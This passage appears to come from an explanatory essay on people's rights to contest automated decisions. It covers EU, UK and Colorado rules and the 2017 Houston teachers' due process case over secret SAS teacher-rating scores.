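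The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR that month, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would give lenders more freedom to automate refusals and make the right to contest them more important.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act also gives people a formal right to complain directly to an organization about how it handles their data.

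In the United States, Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in 2024. A person refused a loan or a job would receive the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the date the law would take effect, so the original version provides no evidence of how well these rights work.

### The Houston teachers

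In an older American case, a legal challenge did change how an institution made decisions. The Houston school district, like Washington, D.C., where Sarah Bax taught, rated teachers with a statistical model based on their students' test results, and it used the ratings to help decide whose contracts to end. The software company SAS ran the model and treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also admitted that it might not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because doing so could change other teachers' scores.

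The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected several of its arguments, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. But he let its due process claim go to trial. Due process is the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Teachers with contracts have a property interest in their jobs, and without access to the calculations, they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

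The judge dealt with trade secrets differently from the CJEU. He reasoned that if secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the district should stop using the scores for such serious decisions. SAS could then keep its secrets, without showing its code to the court or the teachers. This puts more pressure on the institution that buys the software, because it loses the use of the product unless the supplier lets people check it. Under the European approach, the institution can keep using the system while a regulator or court decides how much to disclose, as CK's case illustrates.

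The two sides settled later in 2017. The district agreed not to end teachers' contracts using scores the teachers could not verify. Unlike most individual appeals, the settlement also protected teachers who had never complained.

The loan applicant would find it hard to repeat the union's success. The teachers had a union with lawyers, an interest in jobs they already held, and a government employer bound by the Constitution. A private lender has no constitutional duty to give her a fair procedure, so she has to rely on credit and discrimination laws. The settlement also left open whether any particular teacher's score had been wrong, because the district gave up the scores instead of opening them to inspection.
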